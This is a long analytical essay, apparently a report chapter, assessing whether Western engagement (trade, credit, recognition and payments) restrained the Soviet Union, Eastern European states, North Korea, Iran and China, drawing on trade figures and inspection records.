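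Many observers treated emigration as a measure of relations between the superpowers. The two did move together when emigration was high in 1972 and 1973, when it collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and when it recovered under Gorbachev. But emigration also rose in the late 1970s while relations were getting worse, perhaps because Moscow was trying to save the next arms treaty. The late-1980s recovery also has a domestic explanation, and the Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* linked it at the time to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness.

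The number of departures can't separate these explanations, because it depends on both how many people applied and how many the authorities let go. The diploma tax is better evidence that linkage worked, since Moscow gave it up soon after Congress threatened a specific penalty. Moscow still expected to receive the trade benefits then, but after January 1975 it had much less to gain by complying.

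### What Western machinery added to Soviet growth

Critics feared that Western trade was keeping the Soviet economy going. In the 1970s the economists Donald Green and Herbert Levine used a computer model of that economy to estimate how much Western machinery contributed. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter in a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives their estimate that if Western machinery exports had stayed at their 1968 level until 1972, Soviet growth over the period would have been 29.6% instead of 32.1%.

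The Soviet economy was therefore about 1.9% larger at the end of the five years than it would otherwise have been (1.321 divided by 1.296), which is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Most specialists put the Western share of Soviet capital equipment at only 4% to 6%, so this was a large contribution from a small amount of machinery.

Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, reached a different conclusion from basically the same data. In his model, output depends on labour and on *K*<sub>d</sub> + *wK*<sub>i</sub>, where *K*<sub>d</sub> and *K*<sub>i</sub> are the values of domestic and Western capital, and *w* is the productivity of Western capital relative to domestic capital. If *w* is 1, the two are equally productive per rouble. Weitzman could not rule this out for Soviet industry as a whole in any version of the model.

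But he could rule out very little else. In one version, the 95% confidence interval for *w* ran from −28 to 24, so Western machinery might have been 24 times as productive as Soviet machinery or might have reduced output.

Even if the effect existed, it would have been hard to detect in sixteen years of imperfect statistics. In Weitzman's figures, Western capital made up 1.9% of all Soviet industrial capital in 1975. If it was twice as productive as Soviet capital, and a 1% increase in capital raises output by a third of 1%, its higher productivity would have raised Soviet industrial output by only about 0.6%. Brada and Hoffman argue that such studies also miss the main benefit of Western machines, which was to make the Soviet workers and equipment around them more productive.

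By 1975 Western-built plants produced an estimated 60% of Soviet polyethylene and at least 75% of Soviet polyester fibre. The economist Philip Hanson estimated that imported fertiliser plants costing about 2 billion roubles raised farm output by about 4 billion roubles between 1970 and 1975. But Soviet factories struggled to copy what they bought, and the chemical industry still lagged behind the West. Soviet growth slowed throughout the 1970s, so the imports probably relieved particular shortages without doing much for the economy as a whole.

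### What leaked to the military

Trade could still have been dangerous if even a small part of it went into weapons. In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell, who had supplied 4,000 secret documents. The documents described a KGB unit, set up in 1970, that collected Western science and technology. Weiss reports that the unit had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet officials had requested.

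Détente gave Soviet intelligence new opportunities to collect American technology. From 1972, Soviet specialists visited American companies and laboratories under cooperation agreements. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment and documents in the early 1980s. It also estimated that collectors met about a third of requests each year. This is compatible with Weiss's higher figure if officials renewed the unmet requests, because collectors who met a third of the remaining requests each year would have met about 70% of the original list after three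 years.

The projects that "benefited" from Western material did so in different ways. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), the material raised the technical level of 66% of the projects, let the Soviet Union skip or greatly shorten stages of research in 27%, and let it start new work in 5%. The Pentagon had reason to stress the damage because it wanted tighter export controls. The Soviet collectors whose records it used also had reason to exaggerate their usefulness to their superiors.

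It is hard to say how much of this damage détente caused. The CIA reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union bought technology openly where it could and turned to espionage where it couldn't. About 76% of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled, so détente had not made most of them legal to sell. The theft also continued after détente ended, and the number of projects benefiting from acquired technology rose from well over 4,000 a year in the late 1970s to more than 5,000 in the early 1980s.

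Denial worked better when it was specific. In March 1974, at the height of détente, Nixon prohibited sales of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Twenty years later Gorbachev's former science adviser wrote that the Soviet Union had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer. The Farewell documents led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss says the CIA used the KGB's list of technology it wanted to supply faulty chips and turbines, and that Moscow never found out. He had proposed the scheme, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

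### Poland's borrowing and the gas pipeline

The effect of credit on a communist government is clearer in Poland. Edward Gierek became its leader in December 1970, after troops had shot workers protesting against higher food prices. He borrowed from Western banks and governments to modernise industry and raise living standards. He planned to repay the loans with exports from the new factories, but the exports fell short, and Poland's hard-currency debt grew from about $1 billion in 1971 to more than $20 billion in 1980.

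For several years the loans made Poland calmer and Gierek more secure, but then they made the government vulnerable. Each rise of one percentage point in interest rates adds $200 million a year to the cost of a $20 billion floating-rate debt, and American rates rose steeply after 1979. The government tried to save money by raising meat prices in the summer of 1980, and strikes against the increases led to the creation of Solidarity. In 1981 Poland could not pay its creditors. That December General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and imprisoned thousands of Solidarity's members.

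The United States responded with sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. These led to a quarrel with its allies over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were supplying equipment for the pipeline, some of it under American licence. In June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to those companies. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave way in November. Kissinger opposed the pipeline because he thought it would expose Europe to political pressure. The clearest case of such pressure came 40 years later, when Russia cut gas deliveries during its war against Ukraine. The quarrel showed how little one Western government could deny the Soviet Union if the others were willing to sell. American suppliers had provided only about 14% of the chemical plants the Soviet Union bought from the West in the 1970s.

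Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), argues that debt did more than dissidents to bring down the communist governments of Eastern Europe. These governments borrowed to buy technology and consumer goods, could not sell enough in the West to repay, and borrowed again. Fritz Bartel, in *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), explains the political consequences by comparing East and West. Governments in both had to break promises to their citizens after the oil shocks of the 1970s, but elected governments could impose hardship and survive. Communist rulers lacked a popular mandate to do this, so they eventually had to seek one.

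Events in Poland in the late 1980s fit this well. By then Poland's debt had reached about $40 billion, largely because of unpaid interest. In November 1987 the government held a referendum on painful reforms and failed to win the support it needed. After two waves of strikes in 1988, it opened talks with Solidarity, hoping the union would share responsibility for the economy. The talks led to a partly free election in June 1989, in which Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest.

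However, Poland had also been bankrupt in 1981, and its rulers had responded by imposing martial law. Debt alone therefore cannot explain why they negotiated in 1989. By then, Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Debt gave the government a reason to bargain, and the loss of Soviet protection made repression a much less reliable alternative.

Western loans first helped the Polish regime put off reform and later helped force it into a settlement. The lenders did not plan this result. Most of the money came from banks looking for borrowers and from governments promoting exports.

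### Romania's reward

Romania borrowed heavily too, but its government did not bargain with anyone. Western governments had courted its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, because he disagreed openly with Moscow. He established relations with West Germany in 1967 and condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Nixon visited him the following year. Romania joined the International Monetary Fund in 1972, and in 1975 it obtained the normal American tariffs that the Soviet Union had refused on Jackson's terms.

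Ceaușescu had shown this independence before most of the rewards arrived, so they didn't cause it, but they may have helped him maintain it. The rewards did little for Romanians, whom a large secret police force watched closely.

The yearly waiver under Jackson-Vanik gave Washington some leverage over emigration. Romania let Jews and ethnic Germans leave, often in return for payment from Israel or West Germany. But the law covered only emigration, so Romania's government could meet its terms while treating everyone who stayed as badly as before. In 1988, with Congress increasingly critical, Ceaușescu gave up the tariff benefits rather than submit to further reviews.

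In the early 1980s Romania owed the West about $10 billion. Ceaușescu decided to repay all of it and had done so by the spring of 1989, exporting food and fuel while his people went cold and queued for bread. Debt therefore did not force every communist government to negotiate, because a ruler with an effective enough police force could impose the hardship of repayment on the population instead. Ceaușescu's regime still fell that December in a revolution that killed more than 1,000 people, the bloodiest of that year's changes of power in Eastern Europe.

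### The Helsinki accords

Most of these bargains exchanged money for behaviour, but at Helsinki the West mainly offered recognition. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed the Final Act of a conference on European security. They accepted one another's borders as inviolable and promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. They also promised to respect human rights and to make it easier for families to reunite and for information to cross borders.

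The Final Act was not a legally binding treaty and contained no penalties. American conservatives opposed it because they thought it ratified the Soviet conquests of the 1940s. Soviet leaders seem to have read it much the same way, and their newspapers printed the full text.

Soviet citizens began to quote the Helsinki accords. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence that the government was breaking its promises, and similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 cited the accords in January 1977. The signatory states had also agreed to hold review meetings, so Western delegates had regular occasions to raise the dissidents' cases.

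Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), argues that these promises helped to end communist rule. In his account, the text gave scattered critics a common and respectable demand. When governments arrested them, Western activists and legislators made the arrests an obstacle to better relations. Gorbachev and his advisers wanted better relations, which gave them a reason to accept the human-rights commitments in practice, and doing so made one-party rule harder to defend. ChinaFile adds that détente had advanced the careers of Soviet officials with new ideas, many of whom later worked for Gorbachev.

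The strongest evidence against Thomas comes from 1977 to 1986. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and by September 1982 so few members of his group were free that it dissolved. Jewish emigration fell below 1,000 a year even though the Final Act had promised to help families reunite. For almost a decade the Soviet government could ignore its promises without losing the recognition it had gained from the accords.

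Kotkin doubts that organised opposition mattered much outside Poland. In Czechoslovakia, a country of about 15 million people, Charter 77 gathered fewer than 2,000 signatures by 1989. Poland's opposition was far larger, but it grew out of strikes over prices that had begun before the Final Act. When the strikers of August 1980 demanded free trade unions, they cited an International Labour Organization convention that their government had ratified. This supports Thomas's idea that people can use a government's signature against it, but also suggests that Poles didn't need Helsinki to do that.

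The accords therefore probably helped people who were already willing to organise, and achieved much less where the police could isolate them. But the West gave up very little by accepting Europe's borders, since no Western government planned to change them by force and West Germany had already accepted them in the treaties of the early 1970s. Even a modest contribution to the changes of 1989 would have made such a small concession worthwhile.

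## Inspection records: agreements that paid North Korea, Iran and the former Soviet states for restraint

Since 1991 the United States and its partners have rewarded states for limiting or destroying nuclear capabilities. North Korea received fuel oil and the promise of reactors, Iran received relief from sanctions, and the former Soviet states received money and equipment. Historians of détente have to infer its effects from minutes, memoirs and trade figures, but in these cases inspectors could count fuel rods, centrifuges and missile silos. Their records allow a more direct test of whether the agreements produced real restraint, as supporters say, or gave the states time and helped them conceal whatever the agreements didn't cover, as critics say.

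### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1992 it reportedly told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants under the treaty, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), an audit report for the US Congress, reports that inspectors concluded the country had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let them resolve the discrepancy and announced that it would leave the treaty.

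The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended that crisis. The text, in NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework / Six-Party Talks* (1994), set out an exchange in stages:

1. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its reactors and related plants and let the IAEA monitor them.
2. The United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the lost energy.
3. An international consortium would supply new reactors with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts, with 2003 as the target date.
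4. Once a significant part of that project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA check how much plutonium it had made.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were finished.

Some cross-country studies associate civilian nuclear help with later weapons programmes, but American officials thought the new reactors would be harder to misuse than the old ones.

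The 1994 Agreed Framework does not mention uranium enrichment, the main way to make material for a bomb besides producing plutonium. It did commit North Korea to take steps towards implementing an earlier declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants. American officials could therefore accuse North Korea of a breach when they found enrichment work, but the agreement gave inspectors no means of looking for it.

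### What the freeze prevented

The IAEA kept inspectors in North Korea to monitor five plants: a small working reactor, a fuel factory, a plant for separating plutonium and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on equipment, installed cameras, and visited some unsealed areas with 20 minutes to an hour of notice. GAO reported that by 1998 the IAEA was confident that operations and construction at all five had stopped.

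The small reactor could produce plutonium for about one weapon a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), so eight years of freeze prevented about eight weapons' worth. North Korea had 8,000 spent fuel rods from that reactor, which stayed in storage. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that they held enough plutonium for five or six weapons, and Squassoni (2006), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, estimated six or eight. Without the agreement, North Korea could have had material for another 13 to 16 weapons by late 2002, on top of the one or two that the CIA thought possible.

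Fox News' *U.S. Fears Nuclear Weapons Production Line in North Korea* reported that the unfinished reactors could have produced far more plutonium, enough for more than 50 weapons a year. The US defence secretary had expected North Korea to complete them in 1995 and 1996. But North Korea told inspectors that it had made only about half the graphite blocks for one reactor and none for the other. The IAEA couldn't tell whether this was true or North Korea was hiding reactor parts. If it was true, both reactors were probably further from completion than Washington thought, and the freeze prevented less than the 50-weapon figure suggests.

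The critics have a stronger case on North Korea's past plutonium production. The government would not let inspectors monitor its tanks of liquid nuclear waste or measure the plutonium in the spent rods, both of which held evidence of how much it had made before 1994. It argued that the agreement didn't yet require this. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the deal put off special inspections of suspected waste sites for at least five years. Because the new reactors never reached the stage that would have triggered full inspection, North Korea never had to account for its earlier production.

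The heavy fuel oil given to North Korea was a fairly safe benefit, because power stations can burn it but an army has little use for it. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Jones (1999) told Congress that North Korea had perhaps diverted 5% of the oil, or 75,000 tonnes. The real share could be higher, because the meters at the largest user failed for more than three months in early 1999, while North Korea was reporting unusually high consumption there.

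By 2004 the United States had paid $403.7 million to KEDO, the consortium that supplied the oil and was building the reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). If the freeze prevented only the eight weapons' worth of plutonium from the small reactor, that is about $50 million per weapon, not counting what other countries paid. One consultant estimated that 500,000 tonnes of oil was 45% of North Korea's heavy-oil needs in 1996, so the agreement helped the regime economically. But the regime survived after the deliveries ended, which suggests that it did not depend on the oil to stay in power.

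### Late deliveries and secret centrifuges

The governments engaging North Korea were slow to deliver what they had promised. KEDO often lacked money for oil, and shipments were irregular for the first three years. The Arms Control Association attributed this partly to North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing oil. By June 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the reactors due in 2003 were unlikely to be finished until well after 2010.

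In 1998, with KEDO $47 million in debt, North Korea began maintenance at its plutonium separation plant, according to *Senate Hearing 105-652*. North Korea had already told the IAEA that it needed to keep some of the plant's equipment working in case the agreement collapsed. A frozen plant that still works lets its owner threaten to restart it whenever a payment is late, which is a form of moral hazard.

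Meanwhile, North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment. Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* cites a press account of a CIA report that Pakistan supplied centrifuges and bomb data in 1997 in return for missile technology. The 1994 agreement didn't limit missiles, so North Korea seems to have traded technology from one programme outside the agreement for help with another. In a November 2002 paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA dated the start of the centrifuge programme to about 2000 and expected a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. According to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, the CIA judged that this plant would give North Korea an alternative to the plutonium work it had frozen.

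North Korea may have pursued uranium enrichment as insurance against American delays. The reported deal with Pakistan fits this explanation, since oil was arriving late in 1997. But the CIA dated the larger effort to around 2000, when oil deliveries had become more regular, and North Korea began seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. The reactors were still behind schedule, so delay may explain some of the work. But a secret enrichment plant was mainly useful to a government that wanted to keep the option of building bombs. The agreement had restrained North Korea's plutonium production without changing that aim.

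### North Korea after the oil stopped

Kerr (2002) reported in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 with intelligence about the programme and that, by their account, it admitted to enriching uranium. KEDO's last oil shipment arrived in November, according to VOA. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, and it soon expelled the inspectors and restarted the small reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2004) recorded that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, citing the end of the oil deliveries, and later claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods.

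In the formal models, an engager protects itself against an ambitious rival mainly by withdrawing benefits promptly. The United States and its partners did so, but this also gave North Korea a reason to end the freeze. The rods already contained enough plutonium for five to eight weapons, whereas the uranium plant was at least three years from operating and, at full operation, would have produced enough uranium for two weapons a year.

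Cutting off the oil did not stop North Korea's uranium work, and it removed the restraint on plutonium. Continuing to pay a government caught cheating would have been hard to defend in Congress and might have encouraged more cheating. Even so, Washington might have done better to keep the plutonium freeze and penalise the uranium programme separately, though North Korea might have refused this.

*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimated that North Korea made enough plutonium for about five more warheads between 2002 and 2007. The country tested its first bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017. According to DW, the research institute SIPRI estimated that it had about 60 assembled warheads by 2026 and material for at least 30 more. In 2002, it had material for one or two weapons, and the frozen plants had added no more in the previous eight years. The increase from that level to about 60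 warheads in 2026 averages roughly 2.5 a year.

The comparison makes the agreement look more successful than it was, because North Korea began the uranium programme that later helped build the arsenal while it was still receiving oil. The years after 2002 also included engagement as well as pressure. North Korea had inspectors again for a time before 2009, and Kim Jong Un held summits with President Trump in 2018 and 2019. But the freeze did have a lasting effect. North Korea announced in 2002 that it would resume building the two large reactors, and it never completed either.

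No inspectors have worked in North Korea since 2009, so the IAEA now relies on satellite images and official photographs. In August 2026 it identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had also expanded an older plant there (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*).

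Infobae's *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio* (2026) cites an estimate that North Korea's new uranium enrichment plant could add material for three or four warheads a year. It also reports conflicting official estimates of the country's arsenal. On consecutive days in August 2026, Trump put it at 57 warheads and South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120.

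### How the 2015 deal restrained Iran

Iran's agreement dealt directly with uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for a bomb. Most of the work comes at the beginning, when centrifuges process the most material. The table uses the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 and that a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium at 90%.

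| Enrichment level | Share of the work towards 90% complete | Uranium needed at this level for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 64% | 665 kg |
| 20% | 90% | 114 kg |
| 60% | 98% | 38 kg |

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. It could keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium, less than a third of what one bomb would need at that enrichment level. Iran also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other governments lifted nuclear sanctions and gave Iran access to tens of billions of dollars of its frozen assets.

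From January 2016 to May 2018 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except that its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice went slightly over the cap. Trump then withdrew from the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits until July 2019, when it began to exceed them. It started enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for the explosion.

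The order of events supports the claim that this agreement restrained Iran. North Korea worked on uranium while it was receiving oil, but inspectors found Iran exceeding its enrichment limits only after the United States had withdrawn the benefits. By late 2024 Iran needed two weeks or less to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, although building a usable warhead would probably take several months to more than a year. Sanctions cannot explain the whole change, because Iran was also responding to sabotage and assassinations.

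Critics saw the deal as a way for Iran to wait out the limits. Those on centrifuges were to ease after ten years, and those on enrichment level and stockpile after fifteen. The deal also left out missiles and allowed some research on faster centrifuges, which Iran installed in large numbers after it stopped complying. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. They linked these mainly to work up to the early 2000s, so the traces are evidence of earlier concealment, but not of a secret enrichment programme during the deal. The agreement broke down before the limits expired, so nobody can test what Iran would have done then.

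Limits on one activity can leave others free to grow, as Iran showed in November 2024. It held 401.9 pounds (182 kg) of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran defies international pressure, increasing stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium, U.N. says* (2024), and prepared to stop adding to it. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that this deserved no reward, because Iran could easily reverse it while continuing to produce uranium enriched to nearly 20% and install better centrifuges. As the table shows, uranium at 20% has had about 90% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

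The IAEA's governing board censured Iran days later. The proposed cap was a weak concession, but Iran's programme grew faster without it. By 13 June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had reached 440.9 kg, about 2.4 times the October figure, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The Associated Press (2025) reported that this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

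### Iran after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. The two countries struck Iranian nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that November. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Force therefore seems to have reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, whereas sanctions after 2018 had not.

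However, the strikes also ended most of the inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Vered Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that they have still never seen the plant and don't know its exact location. They also don't know where the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is or how much of it survived. Since uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment, Iran could finish the process in a small hidden plant if it had both the material and the centrifuges.

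Attempts to restore inspections in Iran have repeatedly failed. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in 2025. But Iran cancelled an agreement on access to the bombed plants after the agency's board demanded more information that November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency's chief, Grossi, expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between Iran and the United States.

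By November 2026 inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power station, and Iran was insisting on a wider political settlement first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also said the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. The accusation is convenient for Iran, but an inspector's report on what survived could help an attacker choose the next targets. A government that expects more bombing therefore has a reason to refuse inspections, whether or not it is hiding a weapons programme.

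### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

The former Soviet states already had thousands of nuclear weapons and often lacked the money to guard or dismantle them. In 1991 Congress passed a law by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help them. In its 2013 budget, the Obama administration requested about $880 million for this and related programmes, including $519.1 million for Nunn-Lugar itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), published by DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, gives the following totals.

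| Item | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Russia also converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, which supplied about 10% of American electricity for years, according to Russia Matters. At 25 kg a bomb, the uranium was enough for 20,000 weapons. These gains were much harder to reverse than North Korea's freeze. North Korea could break the seals and restart a reactor within months, but Russia would have to build a new missile to replace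 one that workers had cut up.

The totals don't show how many weapons would have remained without American help. A 1991 treaty already required large cuts, and some missiles were approaching the end of their service lives. The aid probably mattered most for the speed and safety of the work, and for the three smaller states, which had inherited weapons they lacked the means to dispose of. Ukraine also gave up its weapons in return for assurances about its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and 2022, which makes a similar promise less attractive to any government that fears its neighbours.

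The main objection to Nunn-Lugar was that it freed Russian money for new weapons. How much it freed depends on what Russia would have spent on dismantling old weapons anyway. If Russia would have paid for 30% of the work itself, $500 million in aid would free $150 million. In the 1990s Russia struggled to pay its own officers, so it might have left much of the work undone, and aid for that work would have freed nothing. The objection became stronger as oil revenue made Russia richer, but by then Russia was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on its armed forces. Even if the whole Nunn-Lugar request for 2013 had gone to Russia and freed an equal sum, it would have added less than 1% to that budget.

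Russia continued to build weapons that the programme didn't cover. It kept a larger share of its mobile launchers than of its silos, and many of its newer missiles are mobile, which makes them harder for an enemy to find. The scorecard can't show whether Russia shifted its effort deliberately, since it may just have retired older weapons first. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Russia, like the other eight nuclear-armed states, was still modernising its arsenal in 2025. The 1991 law had tried to limit this. Before a recipient could get aid, the president had to certify that it was committed to not replacing the weapons it destroyed, and to forgoing any military modernisation beyond "legitimate defense requirements". But that phrase left plenty of room to count new weapons as legitimate, and the condition did not stop Russia from modernising.

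## Opening to China: what changed and what did not

In return for recognition and trade, Beijing often gave only a promise, sometimes a private one. The United States had to judge China's restraint mostly from intelligence reports rather than inspections. Whether engagement worked depends on which American aim one measures it against, because officials wanted different things from China in different decades.

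### What American officials wanted

In 1967, Richard Nixon wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that America could not leave China isolated forever, to "cherish its hates and threaten its neighbors". He wanted China to change, but mainly in its conduct abroad. By the time he visited Beijing in February 1972, he also wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union and help in getting out of Vietnam. When President Carter announced full diplomatic relations starting in January 1979, he said they would "enhance the stability of Asia". Engagement succeeded quickly as a policy against Moscow. China even let the United States use listening stations in its far west to monitor Soviet missile tests.

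The Tiananmen killings of 1989 ended the goodwill between the two countries, and the Soviet collapse removed their common enemy. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal tariffs conditional on progress in human rights. He dropped the condition a year later, although China had conceded little. One contributor to *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, had been responsible for carrying out the policy and blamed Washington for its failure. The policy had set one American interest against another, and officials fought over which should take priority. The United States could withdraw the benefit but didn't want to, which is the weakness that the formal models identify in conditional engagement.

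Clinton then pursued trade without the human-rights condition. In 1997 he said that engagement would draw China into international arrangements on security, trade, arms control, terrorism, crime, the environment and human rights. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, collects what officials said about Chinese politics. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that progress would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable". Clinton was less careful that year, comparing the pressure for liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and saying, "I just think it's inevitable." In 2000, when he asked Congress to make normal tariffs permanent, he admitted that "we don't know where it's going". Congress agreed, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Four years later the deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick,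 said that closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society".

### War, repression and power

China has fought fewer wars since the opening. Between 1950 and 1969 it fought the United States in Korea, India in the Himalayas and the Soviet Union on their border. In February 1979, weeks after the United States recognised its government, China invaded Vietnam. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, had told President Carter of the plan while visiting Washington. China has not fought a war since, although its forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988 and 20 Indian soldiers on the border in 2020. It also fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and later built and armed artificial islands in the South China Sea.

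The timing doesn't prove that engagement kept the peace. Deng decided to put economic growth first in the same months that he normalised relations with Washington, and a long war would have interfered with growth whatever the United States did.

At home, Chinese people gained much more freedom to choose their jobs, travel and live as they liked, but very little political freedom. Even Johnston, who defends engagement, finds essentially no improvement in traditional political and civil rights and considerable regression under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, with the mass internment of Uyghurs as the most obvious example. In a 2007 book, the journalist James Mann asked what would happen if, in 25 or 30 years, China was rich, fully integrated into the world economy and still repressing organised dissent. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) revisited the question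 with him. The period he described ends in the 2030s, but so far China has developed much as he feared.

China became much more powerful. At market exchange rates, its economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2001 to a little under two-thirds by 2024. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads and described it as the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that was significantly increasing its arsenal.

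### Promises about missiles and reactors

China's exports of weapons technology are better evidence of what engagement achieved, because the United States often asked for something specific. Recognition alone had not stopped the exports. According to the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, China gave Pakistan 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs, along with a bomb design that China had already tested. Khan was a smuggler with reasons to spread the blame, but *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) also cites reports that investigators traced a design found in Libya to China.

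China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the bans on chemical weapons in 1993 and nuclear tests in 1996, and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, in 2004. A government can join a treaty and ignore it, so the individual pledges are more revealing. The table draws on Kan and on Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

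| China's pledge | American reward or threat | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| 1988: stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran | End of a freeze on easing technology sales to China | China helped Iran make its own version |
| 1991–92: follow international guidelines on missile exports | End of sanctions | Chinese firms supplied missile technology to Iran; in 2000 Washington concluded that Pakistan had received complete missiles |
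| 1996: no help for nuclear plants outside international inspection | Threat of sanctions over sales to Pakistan | US intelligence reported further contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme |
| 1997: no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Start of a dormant agreement on selling reactors to China | China dropped two power reactors and a uranium plant; Chinese firms later supplied parts |
| 2000: no help with missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Waiver of sanctions over missiles for Pakistan | A newspaper reported 12 shipments of parts to Pakistan in early 2001; Washington imposed new sanctions that September |

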